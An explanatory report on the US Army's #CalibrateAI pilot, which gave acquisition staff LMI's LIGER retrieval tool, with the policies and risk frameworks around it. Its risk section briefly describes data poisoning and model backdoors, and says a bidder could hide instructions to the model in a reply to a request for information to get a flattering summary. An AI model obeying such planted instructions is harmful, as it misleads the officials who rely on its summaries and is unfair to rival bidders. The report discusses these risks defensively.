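# The US Army's AI pilot for its acquisition workforce

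## What did the Army announce, when, and for whom?

On 18 June 2024, Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, announced that the Army would try out generative AI with its acquisition workforce, the civilian and military staff who define, buy, test and manage its equipment and services. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code on request, and the Army was interested in using it for contracts, policies and related documents. Swanson was speaking at the news outlet Defense One's Tech Summit in Arlington, Virginia. The next day, *US Army to launch AI pilot project for acquisition workforce* (Albon, 2024) reported that the pilot would start in July. It started in October, under the name #CalibrateAI, according to *Army launches pilot to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (U.S. Army, 2024). In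 August 2026, *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* (Urbaniak, 2026) described a newer Army pilot, Army MAX, a platform on which units prepare their requests for services.

Swanson presented the pilot as a way both to save time and to learn what else the technology could do for her staff and which commercial tools the Army might use or add to its own. She said the model would differ from systems like ChatGPT because its training drew on Army data, and that it would cite sources so staff could check where a statement came from. The Navy had already introduced Amelia, a conversational program for technical support, in 2023, and the Air Force and Space Force had unveiled an experimental tool, NIPRGPT, the week before Swanson spoke. The Army's pilot followed its 100-day plan on the risks of AI, which had begun in March.

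The pilot used a large language model. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text, from which it learns which words tend to follow others. Given a prompt, it calculates a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. This works well for text that follows familiar patterns, as contract clauses do. But the procedure does not check the result against the facts, so the model can produce a statement that is false or unsupported by its sources yet reads exactly like the true statements around it. This is usually called a hallucination, and in contracting it might be a regulation that does not exist or a price that no supplier quoted.

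Contracting offices also use robotic process automation, which Jewell's *AI in Contracting* (2026) describes as less famous than language models but heavily used. It carries out fixed clerical steps, such as copying figures from one form into another, but does not compose text, which was the focus of Swanson's pilot.

### The people who buy for the Army

"Acquisition" in military usage is wider than purchasing. It starts with deciding what soldiers need and runs through development, testing and buying to years of upkeep. Richardson (2026), in *Transformation and Readiness of the Army Acquisition Workforce*, counted 28,923 people in this work on 15 April 2026, 94% of them civilians. (Richardson directs the Army Acquisition Support Center and oversees the careers of these staff.) They serve in more than 20 commands around the world, as Marino (2026), in *Acquisition Leaders Highlight Workforce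 Transformation at NPS Symposium*, notes. The largest specialities, with Richardson's head counts a year apart, are these:

| Speciality | April 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical management | 12,530 | 10,898 | −13.0% |
| Contracting | 9,371 | 8,151 | −13.0% |
| Life cycle logistics | 4,473 | 3,847 | −14.0% |
| Program management | 3,658 | 3,268 | −10.7% |
| Test and evaluation | 2,100 | 1,847 | −12.0% |
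| Whole workforce, with smaller specialities | 33,187 | 28,923 | −12.8% |

A tool that drafts contracts most directly affects the contracting staff, who make up a little over a quarter of the workforce. Among them, only contracting officers have the legal authority to sign, change and end contracts for the government, while contract specialists do much of the preparation. Engineers, logisticians and program managers also write a good deal, because the Army has to describe what it wants before it can buy it.

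The workforce Swanson addressed in 2024 was considerably larger than today's. Much of the drop came through the Deferred Resignation Program, under which federal civilians agreed to leave and kept their pay for some months. Between January 2025 and March 2026, 2,877 of the 32,519 eligible acquisition civilians took the offer. Together they had 43,478 years of experience, or about fifteen years each. Even if all these departures fell between the two head counts, they would explain only about two thirds of the drop. The same round of Defense Department cuts included a hiring freeze. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the department plan how to collect and share lessons from the cuts.

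The losses may have fallen less evenly than the table suggests. Richardson's slides describe the effect on commands and specialities as proportional, and contracting's share of the workforce did stay at 28.2%. But *From the DACM* (Harrison, 2026), a column published under Richardson's name a month later, puts the cut at 10% and acknowledges that it left some areas "critically short of talent" while others had people to spare. Both accounts can be right, because contracting as a whole may shrink in proportion to engineering while a particular office loses nearly everyone who knows how to price a missile. The column also describes a "bathtub" in experience, with senior experts and early-career staff both leaving, and the slides mention unexpectedly high attrition among younger employees. Losing experienced staff is awkward when people must check an AI tool's output, because spotting an error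 in a fluent draft takes someone who has written many such drafts.

While its acquisition workforce was shrinking, the Army also reorganized it. Under the plan in the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* (2025), six portfolio acquisition executives are each responsible for a whole field, such as air maneuver or command and control, from the first statement of need to international sales. Each has a senior contracting official on staff with authority to award contracts quickly. Twelve older program offices moved under these six executives. Breaking Defense's *Army makes new tweaks to acquisition portfolios, realigns autonomy office* (2026) reports that the Army has since moved its autonomy office from one executive to another and dropped a planned merger of two others.

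The assistant secretary of the Army for acquisition, logistics and technology is the top civilian in the Army's acquisition system. Doug Bush held the post in 2024, and Brent Ingraham held it by November 2025. Swanson's pilot came from this office. Kimberly Buehler, the office's deputy assistant secretary for procurement, leads on contracting.

The second is Army Contracting Command, which Groom (2025), in *Accelerating the Edge*, calls the Army's main buying agent. One of its centers, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, awarded more than $34.2 billion in 2025 through nearly 14,000 contract actions. The command has also been reorganizing, and on 4 May 2026 it merged its New Jersey center into the one at Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois, according to the U.S. Army's *New contracting structure at ACC equals integrated armaments lifecycle*. The Corps of Engineers and the National Guard Bureau also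 buy for the Army, and their heads of contracting sit with the command's on Buehler's advisory board, as McCreary and Stock (2026) report in *Army Contracting Enterprise Leaders Chart the Way Forward*. But contracting staff are now building and testing tools such as Army MAX at Army Contracting Command.

### One purchase, from need to award

If an Army battalion needs to hire a contractor to maintain its generators, the battalion is the requiring activity, the unit that needs the goods or services. A competitive purchase like this goes roughly as follows.

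1. The battalion works out its requirement: how many generators, where, how soon a broken one must run again, and whether a contract is the right answer at all. This is mostly judgment and conversation.

2. Staff do market research. They look for firms that offer the service and find out their usual terms and prices, then write up the findings. Reading and writing take up most of the effort.

3. The battalion assembles an acquisition requirements package, the documents that the contracting office must have before it can ask for bids. They typically include a description of the work, a cost estimate and whatever justifications the rules demand. This step is writing and checking almost from end to end, and an incomplete package goes back to the unit for repair.

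4. The contracting office turns the package into a solicitation, the published request for bids. It tells companies what the government needs, which terms will apply, what a proposal must contain and how the government will judge it. Here too the work is drafting and checking, because an error in the solicitation carries through to everything after it.

5. Companies send proposals and the Army begins source selection, the formal judging of bids. Evaluators read each proposal against the published criteria and write down its strengths and weaknesses. They may also hold discussions with the bidders. The reading and the written findings are document work, but the choice of a winner is a decision.

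6. The contracting office completes the contract, with its prices and clauses, and the contracting officer signs it. The drafting is document work; the signature is a legal act.

7. A losing company may file a bid protest, a legal challenge to the award, with the agency itself, the GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. The Army then has to defend its decision, largely from the papers that steps 4 to 6 produced. AI has already entered such a dispute: the trade outlet MeriTalk reports a protest over a $450 million Army award that allegedly relied on it.

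The process varies by purchase, and small purchases skip much of it. But from market research to the draft contract, most of the work goes into documents that resemble earlier ones, which is why a tool that generates text looked attractive.

Christ (2026), in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, writes that administrative work early in the procurement process generally slows it down, and Urbaniak describes contracting officers who can spend more time on paperwork than on advising commanders. When Army Contracting Command looked at how the service bought Oracle software, it found 109 separate documents justifying the choice of that brand, written for individual purchases by different Army organizations. Danielle Moyer, the command's executive director, gave the figure in a talk that Bennet (2026) summarized in *Army Contracting Command Exec Director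 Highlights Efforts to Accelerate Software Acquisition*. Moyer's remedy was to consolidate the contracts, which removes the need for many such documents. For some paperwork, this is a better solution than the faster drafting a language model could presumably provide.

### Why the Army wanted the help

In June 2024, Swanson argued that contract writing and policy were laborious specialities and that automation could take some of the load off the people in them. She expected "a huge return on investment" in both. Three months later, her superior, Bush, said at a webinar that a contracting workforce of about 9,000 had to double its workload during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to MeriTalk's *Army Official Touts AI to Boost Contracting Workforce Efficiency*. He saw little chance of hiring more people, so technology would have to help the existing ones.

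The doubling is Bush's own statement, with no published count to support it, and workload is hard to judge from contract totals. Stassis (2026), in *US Army acquisition command awards contracts worth $6.8B in 2026*, reports that the Mission and Installation Contracting Command, the part of Army Contracting Command that buys for Army bases, awarded 21,450 contracts worth $6.8 billion in fiscal 2026, against 22,000 contract actions worth $5.5 billion the year before. The total value rose by nearly a quarter, while the number of transactions fell slightly, if the two counts measure the same thing. Part of the growth came from a contracting brigade that joined the command and brought its own staff. A larger contract can mean more work than a small one, but the work doesn't rise in proportion to the dollar value.

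The staff cuts after the announcement are better evidence for the workload argument. Bush had assumed the workforce would not grow, but the Army's contracting staff fell from 9,371 to 8,151. Even if the volume of work had stayed level, each remaining person would have had about 15% more to do.

The Army also complained that the process was slow. In August 2025 Army Contracting Command (2025) asked companies to propose AI and automation tools. It described its process as "largely manual", with heavy effort going into drafting and several levels of approval, and wrote that high-value contracts routinely took more than a year to award. The command had no reason to understate the problem, since it was seeking tools to fix it, but independent figures support a narrower version of the claim.

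These come from GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), which examined awards above $250,000 across the Defense Department, including the Army. GAO measured procurement administrative lead time, the number of days from issuing a solicitation to signing the contract. For awards of $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 days in fiscal 2019 to 255 in fiscal 2022. For smaller awards, it fell from 36 days to 29. Before Swanson's pilot, then, large awards were slow and getting slower, while smaller ones were already getting somewhat faster. GAO attributes delays to several causes, including the complexity of the purchase, the contracting approach, staff availability and the quality of bidders' submissions. A drafting tool can ease a shortage of staff time but does little about a complicated weapon or a poor proposal.

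The official measure of lead time also makes such a tool harder to judge, because it starts only when the solicitation goes out. It excludes market research and the requirements package, two of the steps that involve the most writing. A tool could halve the weeks a battalion spends on its package without changing the official lead time. It could even increase that figure if hurried packages led to solicitations that the contracting office then had to correct. A fair test would have to track a purchase from the first statement of need, a longer period that GAO calls contract award time.

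Swanson did not promise any particular saving. In her most quoted line, she said, "Might [AI] one day be able to write a contract ..." She added that the Army first had to test the technology and make people comfortable with it. In September, Bush said pilots were already under way for market research, first drafts of requests for proposals, draft contracts and evaluations, which together cover most of the process from identifying a need to awarding a contract. He said the tools would not replace human judgment. But evaluation bears much more directly on who wins a contract than drafting does, so testing AI in evaluations goes further than hoping it might one day write a contract. Bush gave no details of the pilots. A month later, the Army launched #CalibrateAI and described at least one of them.

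## How did the pilot's tool work?

#CalibrateAI gave acquisition staff a tool that searched a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to a question, then had a language model write an answer from them with citations. The tool was LIGER, a commercial product of LMI, a Virginia consultancy that works for federal agencies. The pilot began in October 2024, three months late, and the Army expected it to last until the end of March 2025, as Luckenbaugh (2025), in *Army, Pentagon Explore AI's Potential to Transform Acquisition*, reported.

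### Launch, aims and cost

The Army announced the pilot twice in one week. On 15 October, the U.S. Army's *Army launches pilot program to explore generative AI for acquisition activities* (2024) named LIGER and suggested that staff might use it for "drafting contracts and policies". The version of 18 October introduced the name #CalibrateAI, but dropped both LIGER's name and the mention of drafting. In it the U.S. Army listed four aims:

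- to raise productivity by using AI to gather, organize and generate information for acquisition work;
- to improve accuracy by providing citations;
- to encourage staff to look for new uses of AI;
- to inform a wider trial under the Army's chief information officer, which was looking for an affordable way to adopt such tools across the service.

The first and last of these were new. Three days earlier the Army had instead listed easier access to information and collaboration among staff.

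Of the uses Bush had mentioned in September, the Army described only market research in any detail. A spokesperson told Luckenbaugh that staff would try the tool on responses to requests for information, the notices in which the government asks companies what they could offer before bidding starts. A popular notice can bring in dozens of replies in different formats, and the tool would collect and summarize them so that staff could see differences and trends. LMI's product page, *LIGER™*, advertises the same use. Summarizing replies is a much more modest task than writing a contract, and mistakes are easier to correct because no company has submitted a bid yet.

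The Army and LMI described the terms differently. The Army's second announcement said an unnamed industry partner had developed the tool "at no cost to the Army". Six days later, *LMI to Deliver Groundbreaking AI Solution, LIGER™, to the U.S. Army* (Miniear, 2024) announced that LMI "has been awarded a contract" to provide technical services and products to Swanson's office, using LIGER. Both statements can be true. The Army's phrase literally refers to the cost of developing LIGER, and companies normally pay to develop their own commercial products. The Army could still have paid for installation, support or computing, or LMI could have supplied the tool free under a contract that covered other work. DefenseScoop's *Army kicks off generative AI pilot to tackle drudge work, hallucinations* (2024) named LMI and repeated the "no cost" wording, but did not report any terms that would settle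 the question.

At LMI's 2024 list prices, a pilot version cost $125,000 to install, $250,000 a year to run and $125,000 a year for computing, with no fee per user. Five and a half months at those rates would have come to about $300,000, including installation, but the Army may well have paid less. US Special Operations Command tried LIGER in 2025 under a research agreement that required "minimal upfront investment", according to LMI's *Mission-ready AI*. A cheap pilot makes commercial sense for LMI because its list price for a full deployment was $6.25 million a year.

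### From documents to a cited answer

LIGER uses retrieval-augmented generation, according to LMI's *LIGER™ Generative AI Platform*. Software first finds relevant passages in a document collection, and the model then answers from them. IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?* compares this to answering a question with a book open instead of from memory. LMI has published little about LIGER's individual components, so this section describes how the method usually works and includes LIGER's own features where LMI has described them.

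People first choose documents for LIGER, which reads PDF, Word and PowerPoint files. Users can build separate collections, perhaps one of Army regulations and another of companies' replies to a request for information. Swanson called these "curated document sets", meaning that someone decides what belongs in them and, ideally, removes expired documents.

Software then cuts each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because a regulation of several hundred pages covers too many subjects to match against one question, and a model can handle only a limited amount of text at a time. Where it cuts can affect the search results. If a table of spending limits is in one passage and the sentence restricting it to services is in the next, a search may find the table without the restriction.

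The software next builds an index. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system as having two models, an embedding model that finds the documents and a generator model that writes the answer. The embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores the vectors in a database and records which document and page each passage came from.

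When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages with the closest vectors. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Who approves this purchase?" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a passage on approval limits becomes (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on generator repair becomes (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity score, which can be at most 1 because all three vectors have a length of 1. The passage on approval limits scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The passage on generator repair scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the software leaves it out.

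Some systems match words instead, giving more weight to rare ones, and others combine the two methods, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains. Word matching is useful in contracting because staff often search for a clause by its number, which has little meaning for an embedding model to capture.

The software adds the best few passages to the user's question and sends everything to the language model, which writes the answer. LIGER also adds prepared instructions and examples that specify what the model should produce, in what format and where to find the information. LIGER can work with any language model, and the launch announcements did not name the one the Army used. In June, Swanson had stressed only that it would not be ChatGPT, according to Breaking Defense's *Army teases pilot generative AI program to start in July* (2024).

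Finally, the system attaches citations, which it can do because it has a record of where each passage came from. Users can open the cited document and check the answer against it, but a citation does not guarantee that the answer follows from the passage. The model draws on its training as well as the supplied text, as IBM Research notes, so it can misread a passage or add something from memory. Retrieval makes hallucinations less likely but does not rule them out. LMI has become more careful about this in its advertising. In 2024 it listed "eliminate hallucinations" among LIGER's main functions, but by 2025 it was promising "minimal hallucinations".

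### Did the Army train the model on its own data?

This account of the tool conflicts with the first news reports. In June 2024, Albon and Breaking Defense both reported Swanson's remark about training on Army data. Training and retrieval give a model information in different ways, with different consequences for its users.

Training changes a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces. A developer can add knowledge to an existing model by training it further on plain documents or on labeled examples, such as questions paired with correct answers. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) contrasts both methods with retrieval, which leaves the parameters unchanged and supplies the documents when someone asks a question.

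When a contracting rule changes, someone can update a retrieval system by replacing a file, and the next search can find the new text. A model that learned the old rule in training keeps it spread across its parameters until the developer trains it again, and traces may survive even then. Such a model also has no built-in record of which document a fact came from, so it can't reliably cite one.

Training can still give better answers than retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) describes a test of small, four-billion-parameter models on US medical licensing questions. A model with extra medical training did significantly better than a general model that could search textbook material, and adding the search did not significantly help either model. But such exams test broad knowledge of a field. A contract specialist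 more often needs the exact wording of one current rule and a reference to put in the file, and retrieval is better at providing these.

Public evidence supports the view that #CalibrateAI used retrieval. Both launch announcements described staff querying document sets and getting citations. LMI was more explicit in its 2024 product description, promising "never training the LLMs [large language models] in LIGER™ on any government data" to prevent leaks. A month after the launch, Swanson (2024) wrote in *#CalibrateAI/Project Athena Update* that the Army was gathering library collections to "ground answers in Army language, facts, and referenced documents". She was describing all the tools in Project Athena, the wider Army trial that her pilot had just joined.

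"Instruction-tuned" in LIGER's full name, "LMI Instruction-tuned GEnerative Resource", refers to training that teaches a model to follow requests. This training does not require any Army documents.

Swanson's quoted words from June also fit retrieval fairly well. She told the audience "we can put our CUI data in", referring to controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but that rules require staff to protect. Putting data in could mean loading documents into a searchable collection, which reporters could easily have paraphrased as training. Or she may have had a different design in mind at the time, four months before LMI's role became public. LMI's product pages describe the standard version of LIGER, and the company sold custom development as an extra, so the pages do not rule out special work for the Army. But no public evidence shows that #CalibrateAI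 used a model trained on Army data.

### A question about approval

Suppose a contract specialist at an invented office is preparing an $800,000 purchase of generator maintenance and asks the tool whose approval it needs. Under the office's 2021 approval guide, the contracting officer could approve purchases of up to $500,000, and the head of the office had to approve anything larger. The 2024 edition raised the limit to $1 million, so the correct answer is the contracting officer.

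| Editions in the collection | Likely answer | Citation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 only | The contracting officer can approve it | 2024 guide | Correct |
| 2021 only | The head of the office must approve it | 2021 guide | Wrong, but matches its source |
| Both | Either, or a mixture of the two | Either or both | Depends on the search and the model |

If the collection contains only the old guide, the answer will be wrong even if every part of the system works as designed. The search finds the most relevant passage available, the model restates it accurately, and the citation leads to a real sentence in the guide. A specialist who checks only whether the answer matches the source will accept it. To catch the mistake, the specialist has to check the guide's date or remember that the limit changed.

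Here the mistake delays the purchase by a few days for an unnecessary signature. If the new edition had lowered the limit instead, the same mistake could have let a purchase go ahead without the proper approval.

Having both editions in the collection doesn't solve the problem. They differ by little more than a dollar figure, so their vectors will be almost identical, and a plain similarity search doesn't check which one is in force. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of how outdated information affects retrieval systems, compared cases in which the search found current passages, outdated passages, both or neither. Models did fairly well with current passages alone. Adding outdated ones made the answers substantially less accurate, and outdated passages alone were worse than no relevant passages. It would therefore be safer for the invented office to have no approval guide than to have only the 2021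 edition. The better remedy is to remove old editions or have the software filter them out by date, and both require someone to keep track of what has changed.

The Army planned another check. Its spokesperson told Luckenbaugh that the tool "will indicate when an answer may be a hallucination", but didn't explain how. One common technique is to compare the answer with the retrieved passages and flag any statements the passages don't support. That could catch an invented approval limit, but it wouldn't flag the answer from the 2021 guide, because the guide supports it.

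### Keeping the documents secure

A tool for contracting staff is of limited use if they can't put their working papers into it. Many of those papers are controlled unclassified information, such as a company's confidential prices or evaluators' notes on its bid. A leak could damage the company and give a rival an unfair advantage.

The Army ran LIGER in a cloud environment at Impact Level 5. The Defense Department uses impact levels to rate how sensitive the information in a cloud system may be. Level 4 covers much controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers the kinds that need stronger protection, and Level 6 is for secret material. In its announcement, the Army promised "the highest level of security", which is true only for unclassified data. LMI's *Unlock smarter outcomes with mission-ready AI* now also reports deployments of LIGER at Level 6.

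Inside that environment, access controls limited who could see what. Under the "need to know" rule, staff see sensitive material only if their work requires it, so an official judging bids for generators should not see the bids for trucks. Retrieval suits this rule well because software can check a user's permissions before it searches and leave out forbidden collections. Training a model on the documents makes the rule much harder to enforce, because once the model has absorbed a document into its parameters, there is no simple way to make that knowledge available to one user and not to another. This is a practical reason for LMI's promise not to train on government data. The access controls still depend, however, on staff sorting documents into the right collections.

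A Defense Department system also needs an authority to operate, a senior official's formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. Getting one can require a lot of testing and paperwork. In June 2024, Breaking Defense reported that the pilot would go through its own authorization process. By October, Swanson instead credited "cross-service authority-to-operate reciprocity", in which one military service relies on testing and approval that another has already completed. She did not name the other service.

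The department's leadership had been pushing for this. On 2 May 2024, the deputy secretary of defense signed *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), a memo directing Department of Defense officials to reuse one another's security testing "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great". Officials who could not agree were to take the dispute to their own organizations' chief information officers and then, if necessary, to the department's. The memo covers only cybersecurity, so an approval that the Army reused under it could show that LIGER protected a bidder's prices but not that it summarized them correctly.

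## What safeguards did the Army set beforehand?

Before the pilot began, the Army had a policy requiring users to check whatever a generative tool wrote. It also had a partly finished scheme for protecting AI systems, but this was aimed mainly at sabotage and theft and offered little help with ordinary mistakes. If LIGER cited an expired approval guide, the Army relied mainly on the contract specialist reading the answer to catch the error.

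### The 100-day and 500-day plans

The acquisition office started its 100-day plan in March 2024 to identify obstacles to using AI and prepare for its use in the office's own programs. The plan had five areas of focus and three "sprints", or short periods of work with their own goals, according to AFCEA's *Army Officials Plan to Reduce Cyber Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Explaining the plan to reporters in April, Young Bang, Bush's civilian deputy, said the Army was not going to build better models than industry, so it wanted to adopt industry's. But an outside model can carry hidden faults, and Bang acknowledged in Defense One's *The Army is trying to identify all the obstacles to adopting AI* (2024) that these are easier to deal with when the Army controls the environment where developers build the model.

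The 500-day plan was meant to put the results into practice. Albon reported that Swanson expected it to take 16 months and to inform the Army's fiscal 2026 budget. The work would also contribute to Project Linchpin, a shared environment for developing and vetting AI. The Army hoped Linchpin would make it the first military service with a formal AI program of its own, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*.

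The acquisition pilot was to be at the forefront of this second phase. Breaking Defense named three offices behind it: Swanson's, the procurement office, and the office for strategy and acquisition reform, which worked on policy. The pilot was an odd match for Linchpin, whose first uses were a battlefield targeting system and an infrared sensor.

During the first 100 days, the Army reviewed its spending on AI research and concluded that testing and security were the two biggest gaps holding back wider use. Staff also identified 32 risks and 66 measures to reduce them. By August, Bang was citing about 30 "types of risk or attacks" and about 60 controls, probably the same list in round numbers.

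### Which of the 32 risks are public?

The Army does not appear to have published the full list of risks. The best public guide is an article by Swanson (2024), in *The Calculus of Caution*, which gives several examples. One is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that an AI system relies on. For instance, a company could tamper with map data so that its coffee shop seems nearer than a rival's when a driver asks for the closest one. Swanson also mentions model stealing, which is copying a model without permission; backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input can set off; and the difficulty of seeing how a large language model arrives at its output.

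The mitigations she describes include finding and removing tampered training data and detecting backdoors before anyone deploys a model. But she writes that the acquisition office is "committed to exploring" methods for these. If these mitigations are among the 66, some were research goals rather than working controls.

Most of these examples involve an enemy or a cheat. Swanson also mentions stale data, which might send a driver to a restaurant on the day it is closed, and suggests checking the restaurant's website or calling ahead. The 2021 approval guide is the same kind of failure, and checking a second source would catch that too. When the tool summarizes companies' replies to requests for information, a company could hide instructions to the model in its reply, hoping for a more flattering summary, and the retrieval software might pass them to the model with the rest of the text. Swanson's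 examples do not cover this more specific danger.

### #DefendAI, #BreakAI and #CounterAI

#DefendAI was the Army's scheme for matching safeguards to risks. Officials presented it in May 2024 and said that ChatGPT had suggested the name. Breaking Defense's *DefendAI* (2024) describes three levels:

| Risk | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Weapons and tactical systems | Tailored to the particular use |
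| Medium | Accounting, personnel and other business systems; public websites | Reusable across similar systems |
| Low | Systems cut off from wider networks or open only to Defense Department users | Light, of the kind already built into Linchpin |

A contracting assistant fits two of these rows, since it is a business system but only department staff use it. Swanson's December article instead defines the levels by how valuable a system is and how much harm a compromise could do, but that doesn't settle the assistant's level either. A tool that explains published regulations could need only light protection, while one that holds rival companies' prices needs more. Swanson wanted to use the fewest mitigations that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level, because each one adds cost and delay.

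The framework was also unfinished. The Army asked companies to comment on a first version on 31 July 2024. In December, two months into the pilot, Swanson still described it as something her office was building.

#BreakAI dealt with testing. Conventional software normally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can compare the result with the right answer. A language model may word its answer differently each time, or get it right once and wrong the next. Bang told an audience in October 2024, as MeriTalk reported, that algorithms are "probabilistic" and that the Army did not know how to test the more human-like systems it expected. Swanson's aim was for the Army to be "totally confident" that its models would give soldiers the right answer, according to Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024).

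#CounterAI was about protecting Army systems from attack and countering an enemy's use of AI. It had little to do with contracts. Swanson said the Army would keep some of its findings from these efforts private so as not to help adversaries, which may also explain why the list of 32 risks is missing.

When the pilot began, MeriTalk described it as building on all three efforts, but the U.S. Army's launch statement reports no test of LIGER under any of them. The statement lists the tool's own protections: citations, access controls, a secure cloud and a plan to flag hallucinations. The testing gap also continued after the pilot. In January 2026, around when the 500 days would have ended, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army had made a deal for a prototype called GUARD, meant to detect unpredictable behavior in AI systems for future military operations.

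On a June 2024 panel with Swanson, Florent Groberg, a vice president at the investment firm AE Industrial Partners, urged the Army to be open with companies about what it wanted and then move quickly to use the tools they were developing. "Put some boundaries out there and then go do it," he said. The Army consulted companies on its framework but started the pilot before the boundaries were complete.

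The Army had proposed an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of what went into a model, to help it judge security risks. Companies objected, and in April 2024 Bang said he was working on an "AI summary card" instead, according to Breaking Defense. He shifted the effort to the Army's own testing. The concession was reasonable if the Army could test models well, but in its own review it had just identified testing as one of its two biggest gaps.

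### What the generative AI policy required

Two documents governed the pilot. The acquisition office wrote one of them, a generative AI policy, during the 100 days. That policy required a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves the output before it takes effect. Swanson said this was because "we don't know what we're getting right now." She also wanted people involved because she thought no tool could fully remove bias. The text of the policy does not seem to be public.

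The other document is public and applies to the whole Army. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) on 27 June, nine days after Swanson announced the pilot. The guidance encourages suitable uses of generative AI and discourages commands from banning it. It allows closed tools to handle any information their security approval covers, so LIGER could take controlled unclassified information.

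The guidance adds very few prohibitions to existing rules. Existing limits on classified and sensitive information still apply, including when staff use public chatbots. On commercial networks, commands should get approval from Garciga's office before they use government data to create or retrain a model. Developers should test their tools in a controlled environment, document the training data, and make sure users can tell when a system uses generative AI and can reject what it produces. Most of these instructions are worded with "should" rather than "must".

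The guidance instructs users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". This is its closest equivalent to "human in the loop", a phrase it does not use. Users are responsible for accepting the tool's output and for any product or decision they make with its help, but they are not inherently responsible for what the tool writes. In practice, a contract specialist with an answer from LIGER would have to check it, decide whether to use it, label any document that included it, and be responsible for the result.

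The guidance assigns checking to the user. It doesn't call for a second reader or specify how much the user must know about the subject. It also doesn't specify what to check the answer against, so the specialist in the generator example could reasonably consider the answer verified after comparing it with the outdated guide it cited.

A label shows that AI helped write a document but not whether anyone verified it, which source they used or what they corrected. The acquisition office's own policy may have been stricter, and a contracting officer still had to sign the contract. But the officer could not have told from the label whether a specialist had spent an hour on the regulations or only skimmed the draft.

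### Which rules apply now?

Garciga's guidance stays in force until the Army replaces it, withdraws it or writes it into a regulation. His office was to review it every year by 1 October, but no replacement appears to have become public by December 2026. The National Guard Association's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* reports that a National Guard memo issued in July 2026 supplements existing Army guidance. This suggests that some Army rules still apply, though the memo covers only public affairs.

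The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) was the most important addition. The memo requires the owners of AI systems to capture users' prompts and the output, identify which are official records, and keep those in a form that auditors can trace. Owners must also be able to retrieve them when a member of the public requests government records.

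This fills part of the gap in the 2024 guidance. An auditor could now see that the specialist asked about an $800,000 purchase and that the tool cited the 2021 guide. The log still wouldn't record whether she opened the current edition, unless she did so inside the tool. The rule also came too late for the pilot. The pilot had joined Project Athena, a trial that Swanson expected to run until April 2025. Garciga said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), published that July, that he had only just signed the rule.

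In the same interview, he said the Army had blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's experimental tool, and some others because he was not comfortable with their security, particularly for personal information and, in a couple of cases, sensitive contract data. The 2024 guidance had discouraged commands from banning generative AI, but the chief information officer could still block particular tools.

The records memo also relied on annual training in several subjects, including cybersecurity and records management. In February 2026, following an order to cut mandatory courses across the department, the U.S. Army (2026) reduced cybersecurity and privacy training to once every five years but did not change the schedule for records management. Someone who took the cybersecurity course just before a new AI tool arrived could therefore use the tool for almost five years before taking the course again.

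The Defense Department, which oversees the Army, issued its own guidelines and "guardrails" for generative AI. In December 2024, its central AI office, the CDAO, published a toolkit for applying them, described in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). A year later, the emphasis had moved toward getting people to use the technology. On 9 December 2025, the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, issued a memo titled "Harness Artificial Intelligence Now with GenAI". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) cites that memo alongside the Coast Guard's own rules of behavior.

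In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) set out a strategy for giving all three million of its civilian and military staff access to leading AI models through the GenAI.mil platform. It also ordered its central AI office to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, according to a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. That order could apply to the 2024 guardrails and perhaps Garciga's guidance, but it does not by itself cancel the instruction to verify outputs.

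It is less clear what happened to the #DefendAI framework. The U.S. Army's *ASA(ALT) DES* page for Swanson's former office, now under Rocio Bauer, lists digital engineering, open systems, cybersecurity and system architecture as its areas of practice but does not mention an AI risk framework. The framework may still be on the restricted website to which Swanson's 2024 article directed staff for details.

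## What became of the pilot, and did it work?

The Army does not appear to have published any evaluation of #CalibrateAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot worked. A month after its launch, the pilot joined Project Athena, a broader trial of commercial generative AI tools. In May 2025 the Army opened a service-wide AI platform from a different supplier, Ask Sage. Officials have since given many figures for time saved with AI, but very few concern acquisition staff and none comes from a controlled comparison.

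### From #CalibrateAI to Project Athena

Garciga ran Athena with the Army's Office of Enterprise Management. Swanson announced on 19 November 2024 that the trial, due to end in April 2025, would compare the tools' features, uses, costs and hosting arrangements. The Army collected both prompts and reference documents for the trial, which made sense because tools are hard to compare when they answer different questions using different documents.

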